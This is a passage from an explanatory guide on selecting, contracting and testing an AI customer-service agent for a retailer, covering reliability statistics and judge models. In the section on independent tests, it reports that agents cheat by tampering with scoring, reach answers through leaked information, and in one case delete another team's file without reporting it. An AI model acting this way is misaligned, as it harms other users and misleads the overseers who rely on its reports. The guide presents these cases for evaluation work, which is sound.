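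Voluntary disclosure is uneven. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition of an annual assessment, gave developers an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The fall is somewhat hard to interpret because the researchers changed the criteria, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* acknowledges, and added companies. Disclosure was weakest on training data, computing power and what happens after release.

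Scores also varied widely. The 13 companies fell into groups scoring around 75, 35 and 15, with IBM at the top (Stanford University, 2025). Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that developers selling mainly to businesses were considerably more transparent than the rest. That is encouraging for a business buyer, but only four companies were in the business-focused group, and a high transparency score does not mean a model is accurate.

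### Independent tests

Tests by outsiders can reveal differences that no provider advertises. One test in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Scores for 20 models ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

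Cheating here means tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without filing a report. Similarly, an assistant that a retailer tells to reduce open complaints could close them without resolving them.

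A model's developer is a poor predictor of how often the model cheats. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, both far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models also rank differently on different tests. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. An assistant that reads customers' emails needs that resistance as much as honesty.

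Small gaps between scores mean little. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, for example, but Faisal gives a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. But sampling error cannot explain a gap as large as 0.8% to 62.8%, and a buyer should have a very good reason for choosing a model near the bottom.

A low measured rate of cheating can also mean that some cheating went unnoticed. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, used a language model to search for cheating in its own evaluations and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. NIST found agents that solved benchmark tasks with information they were not meant to have.

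A buyer should check who pays the tester. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers. The non-profit Transluce discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that donations from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees made up 32% of its 2025 revenue, and donations from those of OpenAI employees made up 6%. Such ties are a reason to prefer testers who publish their methods, though they do not invalidate a result.

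Most outside evaluators have tested models through external interfaces before release, according to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Some are now getting more access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving the non-profit METR access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. This work concerns the risks of developing very powerful models, so it may be more useful to the retailer for judging the company than for judging the product.

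### Trials on the deployer's own cases

Public tests rarely resemble a deployer's own task, so the retailer could take 200 past conversations, remove personal details, and run each several times through three candidate models. Every candidate should get the same policy pages and a dummy refund tool. Staff who score the answers should not know which model wrote them.

If engineers have spent months adjusting the prompt to one model, that model starts a trial with an advantage unrelated to its quality. The trial is fairer if the team spends the same effort adjusting the prompt for each candidate, then scores them all on conversations it didn't use for the adjustment.

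A trial of this size is too small to show which of two good models is better, though it can eliminate a bad one. Suppose one model handles 192 of the 200 conversations correctly and another handles 188. If both were really 95% accurate and made their errors independently, a gap at least that large would appear about two times in five. The retailer might then reasonably choose the cheaper model, or the one with the better contract.

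### Contract terms

The contract should name the model snapshot and list the changes that require notice. Abraham and Bucknall's proposal for regulators contains a useful starting list: hidden instructions, filters, document retrieval, routing between models, tools, the computing budget for each answer, and the program that splits text into tokens. A deployer could add numerical precision. Notices should go to a monitored address, because the deployer may miss a warning posted only on a web page.

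Retirement terms should fit the deployer's calendar. Suppose the retailer needs six weeks to test a replacement and allows no changes between 1 November and 10 January. If the provider gives 90 days' notice on 1 October, the old snapshot is retired on 30 December, and the retailer has only a month to test before its freeze begins. With 180 days' notice, it could wait until the freeze ends in January and still finish comfortably. The provider should also keep both the old and new versions available for a while so that the retailer can compare them.

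Customers will type names, addresses and sometimes card numbers into the assistant. The contract should therefore state whether the provider may train on conversations, how long it keeps them, where it stores them, and which staff and subcontractors can read them. A company that hosts another developer's model may set different terms from that developer.

A small retailer usually has to accept standard terms, but it can compare them between providers and reject the worst. It is difficult for the retailer to check whether a provider keeps to its terms, since no provider in the scorecard lets customers verify what it serves. Regular re-testing can expose some breaches, and a written term then gives the retailer grounds to complain.

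### Hosted or open-weight

Deployers can use a closed model through a provider, run an open-weight model themselves, or use an open-weight model on somebody else's servers. They often overlook the third option, which lacks much of the stability that makes open weights attractive.

| | Hosted by its developer | Open-weight, on a host | Open-weight, on the deployer's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Snapshot lasts until retirement, but its surroundings may change | Host may change precision or withdraw the model | Fixed for as long as the deployer keeps the files and software |
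| Inspection | Inputs and outputs | Published parameters, but not how the host runs them | Parameters and internal activity |
| Cost | Mostly by use | Mostly by use | Machines and staff, however few the customers |
| Capability | Includes the strongest models | Usually behind the strongest | Usually behind, and limited by the hardware |

Release notes from Groq, a hosting provider, describe automatically redirecting requests for older model names in Meta's Llama family to newer variants. The old parameters remain available for download, but a customer who relied on Groq to serve them would get a different model.

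If the retailer ran the model itself, it would control every update and have access to the model's internal activity, which may help with checks at run time. It would also be responsible for security, filters and outages. Open weights do not guarantee good behaviour. The four open-weight models in Gray Swan's cheating test scored between 16.6% and 44.1%, worse than the best hosted models but better than the worst.

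Cost depends heavily on volume. The software resends the system prompt, policy and earlier messages at every turn, so each conversation might use 20,000 tokens. At that rate, the retailer's 50,000 monthly conversations would use a billion tokens, which would cost £1,000 at an assumed £1 per million. Two rented GPU servers, one of them a spare, would cost about £4,400 a month at an assumed £3 an hour each, excluding maintenance. They would be cheaper only above roughly 220,000 conversations a month, if they could handle that many.

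On these assumptions, the retailer should probably choose a hosted snapshot from a provider that gives long notice before retiring models. It could also keep a copy of an open-weight model that did well in the trial, in case the provider withdraws the snapshot before a successor has passed the retailer's tests. A hospital that cannot send records outside its own network might well choose to run a model there instead and accept weaker performance.

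## Setting a reliability target and measuring against it

Once the retailer has a model and a contract, it has to decide how often its assistant may be wrong. Until it does, the reviewer at the release gate has no grounds to refuse a release, because no test result would count as too bad.

### Defining a failure and a tolerable rate

Engineers cannot calculate a system's reliability until they have agreed what counts as a failure, what demands the system will face and what conditions it will run under. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that nobody has settled these definitions for AI agents in general. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, users can ask it for anything, and the software around it keeps changing. A deployer has an easier task because it needs definitions for only one product.

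The retailer could begin with refunds. A refund decision is wrong if the assistant pays a claim that the returns policy excludes, refuses one that it allows, or pays the wrong amount. The target applies to ordinary customer messages, handled by one named model snapshot with the current system prompt and policy and a working order database. Before testing, two staff members should separately label the same 100 past decisions. If they disagree about five of them, the definition is too vague to support a target of one error in 1,000, and someone has to decide how to label cases such as a goodwill refund on day 31.

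Most of an agent's failures are harmless, but a few are catastrophic. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes this pattern as heavy-tailed severity. One dangerous reply among a thousand clumsy ones would barely change a single overall failure rate, so each level of severity needs its own target. The figures below assume 50,000 conversations and 3,000 refund decisions a month.

| Failure | Severity | Tolerable rate | What that allows |
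|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a needless question | Low | 1 in 50 conversations | 1,000 a month |
| Makes a wrong refund decision | Medium | 1 in 1,000 decisions | 3 a month |
| Tells a customer that a dangerous product is safe | High | 1 in 1,000,000 conversations | 1 every 20 months |

The tolerable error rate should be based on the cost of errors and the performance of whatever the assistant replaces. If a wrong refund decision costs £40 on average, three a month cost £120. Tightening the target to one in 10,000 would save at most £108 a month and would need ten times as much testing. If the retailer's own staff get one decision in 200 wrong, one in 1,000 is an improvement.

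### The rule of three

Suppose the assistant makes n refund decisions in a test and gets every one right. If its true failure rate is p and the decisions are independent, the chance of such a clean test is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. To support a claim of at most one wrong decision in 1,000, the retailer needs about 3,000 trials with no wrong decisions, which is as many decisions as its customers generate in a month.

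A test with one failure can still support the claim if it has more trials. The chance of seeing at most one failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and setting this to 0.05 gives np ≈ 4.74, or about 4,750 trials when p is 0.001.

The 95% is a property of the test, not the probability that a passing assistant meets the target. An assistant that misses the target will pass at most 5% of the time, but so will one that only just meets it. Even a good system can therefore fail a short test, as the last column shows for an assistant that errs once in 10,000 decisions, a tenth of the target error rate.

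| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that the better assistant passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 97% |

The retailer has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it plans 3,000 trials, sees one failure and then extends the test to 4,750, it gives a bad assistant a second chance to pass. An assistant with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 would pass that two-stage test about 7.6% of the time. If engineers rewrite the prompt after a failure, they have a new system and must start the trials again.

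Running 3,000 trials costs £60, assuming 20,000 tokens a conversation and £1 per million tokens. Checking the 3,000 decisions by hand takes 100 hours at two minutes each. A judge model, a language model that scores another's outputs, is faster but makes errors of its own. A scorer that is wrong once in 100 cases is little use for confirming a failure rate of one in 1,000.

### What the rule assumes

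The test cases have to resemble real traffic. Suppose 2% of refund requests come from people trying to trick the assistant, and it wrongly grants 5% of those. These requests alone would produce one wrong refund in 1,000 decisions, which is all the target allows, and a test set written by helpful colleagues would contain none of them. A random sample of past conversations is a better source, although customers may behave differently once they know they are talking to a machine.

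The trials also have to be independent, so running 300 conversations ten times each does not count as 3,000 trials. If the assistant gets a conversation right once, it will probably get it right again. For an agent built on Anthropic's Sonnet, *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) attributed 78% of the variation in repeated scores to differences between tasks and the rest to differences between runs of the same task. With that much similarity, the retailer's 3,000 runs would provide about as much information as 370 independent ones, according to a standard formula from survey statistics.

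Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty in *APIFlow-Bench* with tasks that none of their 19 models solved in five attempts each. If the 95 attempts at a task were independent, the success rate per attempt would be below about 3%. But attempts by one model resemble each other, so the researchers counted models instead, and could say only that a model's chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts was below 14.6%. The 19 models came from roughly seven separate training pipelines, and counting pipelines raised the bound to 34.8%.

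Finally, the system has to stay the same, because a result applies only to the model snapshot, prompt, tools and policy that were tested. After an unannounced update, the clean trials are no longer evidence about the system that answers customers, and the retailer may not know this.

Even careful testers can struggle to tell whether this has happened. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) tested models on 30 engineering problems that a good engineer should reject as flawed. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of them in three runs, but only 12 in a later one. The test could not show whether the served model had changed or its results simply varied more than the first three runs suggested. Rerunning 100 refund cases every night would give the retailer some warning: it would catch a jump to a 3% error rate about 95% of the time, but would miss a rise to 0.5%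 on most nights.

### Very low failure rates

Testing can support a target failure rate of one in 1,000, but it soon becomes impractical for lower rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, calculates where this limit lies. It treats a program as a black box that fails with the same small probability p on every input, so the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Software that controls an aircraft may need a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, or an average of ten billion hours between failures. Testers would wait an average of more than a million years for one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

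Engineers had hoped to avoid this by fixing bugs as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aircraft standard after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. The method is even less suitable for a language model, since adding a sentence to the prompt can fix one failure and cause another.

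Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini also published a paper on these limits in 1993. By a simple Bayesian calculation, someone who starts with no preference among the possible failure rates and then sees 3,000 clean trials should give the next 3,000 only about a 50% chance of being clean as well. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concludes that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability that way.

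Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. The retailer's assistant, which makes about four refund decisions an hour, is such a system, so testers can easily run 3,000 trials. But showing that it meets the target for dangerous products would take three million clean conversations and, at two minutes each, 100,000 hours of checking.

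If a filter misses one safety question in 1,000, and the model answers one safety question in 1,000 wrongly, the combined failure rate is one in a million only if the two fail independently. Butler and Finelli found the same assumption unjustified for backup programs written by separate teams. A strangely worded question about a cracked kettle might well get past the filter and also get a wrong answer from the model. Ordinary tests can still find such failures, but they can't show that the failures are rare enough, so the retailer would do better to keep the assistant away from safety questions as far as it can.

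### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Developers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This suits a programmer who can try several answers and keep the one that works, but a customer asking for a refund gets only one answer. For the customer's case, the more relevant measure is pass^k, which *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines as the probability that k executions of a task all succeed, averaged across tasks.

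If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed, is pᵏ. At 80% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in five is 99.97%, but the chance of five successes is only 33%. The same multiplication applies to the steps of one long task. If each step works 99% of the time, all the steps succeed in 90% of ten-step tasks and 67% of forty-step tasks.

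Real agents usually do better than this multiplication predicts, because their failures cluster on certain tasks. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds and order changes, and ran each task 20 times. After each run, code checked whether the database held the right records. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. If every task had been equally difficult, it would have completed only about 0.03% of them all 20 times.

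Failures are easier to manage when they are clustered than when they are random. If an assistant always mishandles gift-card refunds but nothing else, staff can find the fault and work around it, whereas they would find no pattern if it failed on a random fifth of all requests. The failures of Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model in the same study, were closer to random. It solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time.

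Successes and failures also cluster among the steps of a task. Wan and colleagues built chains of 20 dependent subtasks. Multiplying the success rates of the separate subtasks predicted that agents would complete 41% of the chains, but they completed 74%. Part of the gap arose because the grading did not check every intermediate step, and part probably because models that can handle the start of a chain tend to handle the rest. The ten-step calculation therefore illustrates the risk of long tasks but does not predict their success rates well.

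A system's total score can stay the same while its results on many individual tasks change. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 of 555 tasks in each of two successive rounds, but 30 tasks changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass. It averaged 85.5% over three rounds but passed only 78.2% of the tasks in all three.

Measures of consistency are noisy. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* includes two sets of repeated runs of the same Sonnet agent with the same settings. In one set, 25% of 87 tasks changed outcome between runs. In the other, which used 50 of those tasks, 46% did.

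For fraud, the retailer should also look at pass@k, counting an attempt as a success when the customer gets an invalid claim approved. If the assistant approves a certain invalid claim 2% of the time, a customer who makes the claim in 20 separate conversations has a 33% chance of getting the money. A record of refused claims that carries over between conversations would prevent this without any improvement to the model.

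### Twelve measures in four dimensions

Success rates don't measure everything a deployer cares about, such as whether a reworded request gets the same treatment. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University surveyed how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and industrial processes, and found the same four concerns in every field. They turned these concerns into twelve measures for AI agents, each scored from 0 to 1. The table gives the main formulas.

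| Dimension | Question | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result when it repeats a task? | Average over tasks of (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed |
| Robustness | Does it cope with rewording, tool faults and changed data formats? | Accuracy under the change ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | 1 − average of (c − y)², where c is confidence from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
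| Safety | How often does it break a rule, and how badly? | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations) |

An agent that succeeds in three runs out of five scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04 for consistency on that task. An agent that fails all five runs scores 1, because this formula measures only whether the result is the same each time. The full consistency score also covers whether the agent uses similar actions in a similar order and whether its costs are stable. Overall reliability is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

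The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. From GAIA, they used 165 research questions that require web browsing and file handling. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline and an online shop. The researchers used only the airline tasks, which include refunds and cancellations, and excluded those with known errors, leaving 26 of 50. Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. In further runs, the researchers paraphrased each instruction in five ways, made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, or changed the format of data. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and a judge model checked for broken rules.

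Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but reliability rose much less. The group publishes its scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Three of the tracker's pages show the change on the airline tasks: *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
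|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Consistency | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Safety | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

More than four fifths of the rise in overall reliability between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5 comes from predictability. GPT-5.5 estimates its own performance much more accurately, but is only slightly more likely to do the same thing twice. It is debatable whether the total gain on these tasks is small, since the distance from a perfect score fell from 0.30 to 0.11, and Rabanser and colleagues themselves call the τ-bench gains moderate. Their case for small gains is stronger on GAIA, where reliability barely improved and neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor.

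Wrong charges and refunds, which matter directly to a retailer, were the most common violation on τ-bench. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of tasks, or about one in 16, but its safety score was still 0.96 because the formula multiplies that share by the severity. Most models coped well with failing tools, but several did noticeably worse when someone reworded the instruction. On the airline tasks, most models' confidence ratings were no better than chance at picking out the tasks they had got wrong, so the retailer should not rely on such ratings to decide which refunds a person checks.

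The study used only two benchmarks, which cover very little of what agents do, and ran each model inside only one set of supporting software per benchmark. The judge model may have misread some violations. The researchers acknowledge that their choice and weighting of the measures are subjective, and they warn that temperature zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. With only five runs per task, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on a task will succeed in all five runs 59% of the time and look perfectly consistent. Running 26 tasks five times gives 130 trials, far too few to test a target of one in 1,000.

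Figures quoted from the first version of the paper are out of date. That version's consistency formula gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results, a mistake that four readers spotted. The researchers also found that agents could sometimes get the GAIA answers from a stored file or public websites, and they blocked the routes they had identified.

### Whether better models will make this unnecessary

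One objection is that reliability is the same thing as capability. A model that was always right would also be perfectly consistent, and could justifiably report full confidence. Developers who kept improving accuracy would then get reliability without working on it separately.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They expect this gap to remain because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Two models with the same accuracy can still differ in important ways. Engineers can debug a fixed set of failing tasks or route them elsewhere, but they can't do this when a model fails on different tasks each time.

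In late November 2026, their tracker still covered the same 15 models and did not include the latest ones, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Other researchers have tested newer models repeatedly, but they measured mainly consistency, and their results partly support each side.

In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both passed 44% of single attempts. Over eight attempts per task, Astra solved more tasks at least once (76% against Sol's 64%) but fewer in all eight (13% against 18%). GLM-5.2 passed only 29% of single attempts but solved 16% of tasks in all eight, more than Astra. Ranking these models by single-attempt accuracy would give the wrong order for any job that needs a correct result every time.

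*OpenGameEval* (2026), a test of programming inside a game engine, gives the objection more support. Its ranking of models by success on a single attempt was close to its ranking by success in all five attempts, with a correlation of 0.90. But the success rate was about 31 percentage points lower for solving a task in all five attempts than for solving it at least once. A buyer could reasonably use single-attempt accuracy to shortlist models, but not to decide whether one may pay refunds unsupervised.

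Which model is more consistent also depends on the type of work. On the coding tasks of *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 36, but Astra did so in all five runs on 15 tasks and Opus 5.5 on only 9. On the financial audits, Opus 5.5 kept far more of its score over repeated attempts than Astra did, passing 69% of single attempts and 44% of tasks eight times in a row. The retailer therefore can't take a consistency figure from either benchmark, and has to run its own refund cases repeatedly on each model it is seriously considering.

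## Building test sets and scoring outputs

To run its own cases, the retailer needs a test set, a fixed collection of cases with agreed criteria for a good output. It also needs a way to score thousands of outputs. Code, people and other language models can all score them, but all three make mistakes.

### From past conversations to test cases

Anthropic's developer documentation advises teams to build test sets that match the mix of tasks real users bring and include edge cases. The retailer should keep ordinary conversations and edge cases in separate collections. The first is a random sample of 300 past conversations, with personal details removed, to test how the assistant handles ordinary traffic. The second has 100 cases covering gift cards, safety questions, attempted fraud and anything else that a random sample might contain once or not at all. A combined pass rate would not reflect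 performance in any real month, because these rare cases would make up a quarter of the total.

Each test case has to include everything the assistant would have seen, such as the order record and that day's policy page. Otherwise the correct answer may change when somebody edits the policy.

As with the definition of a wrong refund, two people who apply a criterion separately should reach the same verdict. This makes "the reply gives the correct return deadline" a suitable criterion, unlike "the reply is helpful". Staff who know the policy then label the cases without seeing each other's answers. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, agreement between two experts ranged from 0.80 for one quality to 0.40 for another, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The retailer should rewrite or drop any criterion with agreement near 0.40 before using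 it to score outputs.

Before anyone adjusts the prompt, the team should set aside about a third of the cases and run them only before a release. If the assistant passes 96% of the cases used to adjust the prompt but only 88% of the set-aside ones, the engineers have probably fitted the prompt to the cases they could see.

The collection should grow as staff find failures in use. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) describes a system at the software company Descript that replays real user projects and reports on quality, cost and speed within six hours of a model change. Descript uses signs of user dissatisfaction to guide the system's development. The retailer should score past failures separately, because they are harder than ordinary conversations and would lower the pass rate even as the assistant improved.

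### Faults in the test set

Even published test sets can contain many wrong labels. *SALUS* (2026) reports a manual check of 298 database-query tasks that found 166 errors. In 134 of them, the reference answer was wrong.

An otherwise reliable scoring rule can fail a correct response if the expected answer is wrong. In a case from *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a customer asked an agent to cancel two flight reservations and give the total cost of any others. The agent cancelled the right ones and correctly reported $708. The test required the reply to contain "1628", so it recorded a failure.

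Staff can find errors in a test set efficiently by rechecking the questions that a system answered confidently but got no marks for, as *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) did. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) offers a sensible rule for attributing a failure to the test: the agent must have followed the written policy, reasonably done what the user wanted, and failed because of a fault in the specification. But wrong labels can also let bad answers pass, and a team that rechecks only failures will only correct its score upwards, so staff should also recheck a random sample of passes.

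Unseen cases can leak in ordinary ways. An engineer might paste a failing conversation into the system prompt as a worked example, and the assistant would then pass that case without being better at similar ones. Someone might also save the test set in a folder that the assistant's document search covers. The team should move a leaked case to the working set and replace it with a recent conversation.

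People also change their idea of a good answer as they read outputs, which researchers call criteria drift. By the fiftieth reply, a member of staff may have noticed that the assistant apologises three times in every message, which the criteria don't cover. One practitioner interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) turns such reactions into a growing list of quality markers. The retailer can do the same if it dates each version of the criteria and relabels earlier cases after each change, since labels made under different criteria aren't comparable.

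### Exact rules, people and judge models

The figures in this table are based on 3,000 outputs, two minutes of staff time for each, and a judge model that reads 3,000 tokens per output at £1 per million tokens.

| | Exact rules | People | Judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Almost nothing once written | 100 hours | About £9, plus human labels to check the judge |
| Coverage | Amounts, order numbers, tool calls | Anything the staff understand | Most qualities of a text |
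| Common errors | Rejecting a correct answer in an unexpected form | Disagreement, fatigue, changing criteria | Accepting bad answers, favouring long ones |

Anthropic ranks code-based scoring as the fastest and most reliable method. The retailer can use it for refunds by comparing the order number and amount in each request with the correct ones. It needs people or a judge model to score the wording of replies.

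People who score outputs have to know the subject. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared expert ratings of summaries with those of crowd workers and two judge models. Both models agreed with the experts more than the crowd workers did on coherence, consistency and relevance. Hiring cheap labellers who haven't read, say, the company's returns policy could therefore be worse than using a judge model.

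Anthropic also recommends using many automatically scored questions rather than a few hand-scored ones, even if the automatic scores are slightly less accurate. This is good advice for finding failures but weaker advice for estimating a pass rate, because a larger test does not reduce a scorer's systematic errors.

### How well judge models match experts

Strong judge models sometimes agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas. On average, their scores correlated at 0.57 with each other's and 0.59 with GPT-6 Astra's. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts chose between pairs of research reports. The judge model agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time.

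Matching experts who barely agree is a modest achievement, though. The experts in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) agreed much more about the design of experiments (a correlation of 0.73), but the judge's correlations with them were only 0.41 and 0.54. That comparison used only 60 cases, so the gap is uncertain.

In a larger study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 American physicians compared answers to real clinical questions in their own specialties. Three judge models then compared the same pairs of answers. The judges generally agreed with the physicians about which of the four systems was best but ranked the others differently. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers, and its rankings had a correlation of −0.20 with the physicians'. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.47. Combining the three judges did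 not solve the problem, as their joint correlation was −0.07. Correlations over four systems are rough, but the retailer would still be wise to choose a judge from a different developer than its assistant's.

Judges have other biases too. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists preferences for answers in a certain position, longer answers and emotional language, and a tendency to overlook faulty reasoning when the conclusion is right. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested twelve biases and found several even in strong models, although the models it names are now old. The retailer can check its own judge by adding three polite sentences to a wrong answer and seeing whether the verdict changes. If it asks the judge to compare two answers, it should also swap their order to see whether the verdict changes. Human raters can be biased too, as the physicians tended to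 rate longer answers as more accurate.

Leniency may be the most damaging weakness of a pass-or-fail judge. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid. Overall accuracy was a poor measure of this problem because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would have been right 92.5% of the time. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four of the 14 models judged it invalid still caught only 30.9% of the invalid feedback. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may be stricter, but the retailer needs to measure how often its judge accepts bad outputs and how often it rejects good ones, rather than rely on overall accuracy.

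### Correcting the pass rate

Sensitivity is the share of good answers that a judge accepts, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it rejects. If the true share of good answers is t, the judge's pass rate combines the good answers it accepts with the bad ones it misses:

observed = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for t gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

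true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the retailer's judge accepts 97% of good answers, rejects 60% of bad ones and reports a 90% pass rate. The true rate is then (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.97 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.57, or about 88%. The correction is small because the judge wrongly passes about 5% of all answers and wrongly fails about 3%, so the errors nearly cancel. If only half the assistant's answers were good, the errors would not cancel, and the judge would still pass 69%.

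The retailer has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from answers that its staff have also labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which about 200 labels, split evenly between good and bad answers, produce a 95% confidence interval 10 points wide. For the retailer's judge, 200 labels and 3,000 judged answers would give a margin of about six points either way, and halving that margin would take roughly a thousand labels.

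Bad answers are harder to collect than good ones. If 12% of answers are bad, staff have to label about 800 random answers to find 100 bad ones. They can't save time by labelling only the answers that the judge rejected, because that would distort the estimate of specificity. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) shows the effect of labelling too few bad answers. It based one specificity estimate on three labels, and three of its four corrected rates came out below zero. Its labelling form also displayed the judge's verdict, which pulls people towards agreement, so the retailer should hide the verdict from labellers.

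With a judge this lenient, the formula isn't the best use of 200 labels. If staff labelled 200 random answers and ignored the judge, the margin would be about 4.5 points. Lee and colleagues found the same on a benchmark of chatbot answers, where human labels alone were more precise than the correction for all seven judges they examined. On an easier benchmark, the correction could already be more precise than human labels alone.

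The PPI++ method combines human labels with the judge's scores. It starts from the pass rate in the human-labeled sample and adjusts it by part of the difference between the judge's pass rates on the full test set and on that sample. With the same 200 random labels, the retailer's margin of error would be about 3.6 points.

The retailer needs fresh labels whenever it puts a new model behind its assistant, because a judge's sensitivity and specificity can change with the model it is scoring. The older formula is attractive because a team could measure the judge once and reuse the figures for every later model, but that reuse is risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that, on biology questions, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for one model's answers but only 1.09 for another's, where 1 means that the verdicts carry no information.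 In one comparison, using the same figures for both models gave a confident result in favour of the worse one.

### Repeating the same measurement

A judge on a shared server can also give different verdicts on the same output. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, set out to test whether a model can predict from part of a worked solution whether the final answer will be right. They preregistered the study, fixing their thresholds before collecting the data. The observing model's measurements had to be repeatable, and they failed this requirement both times.

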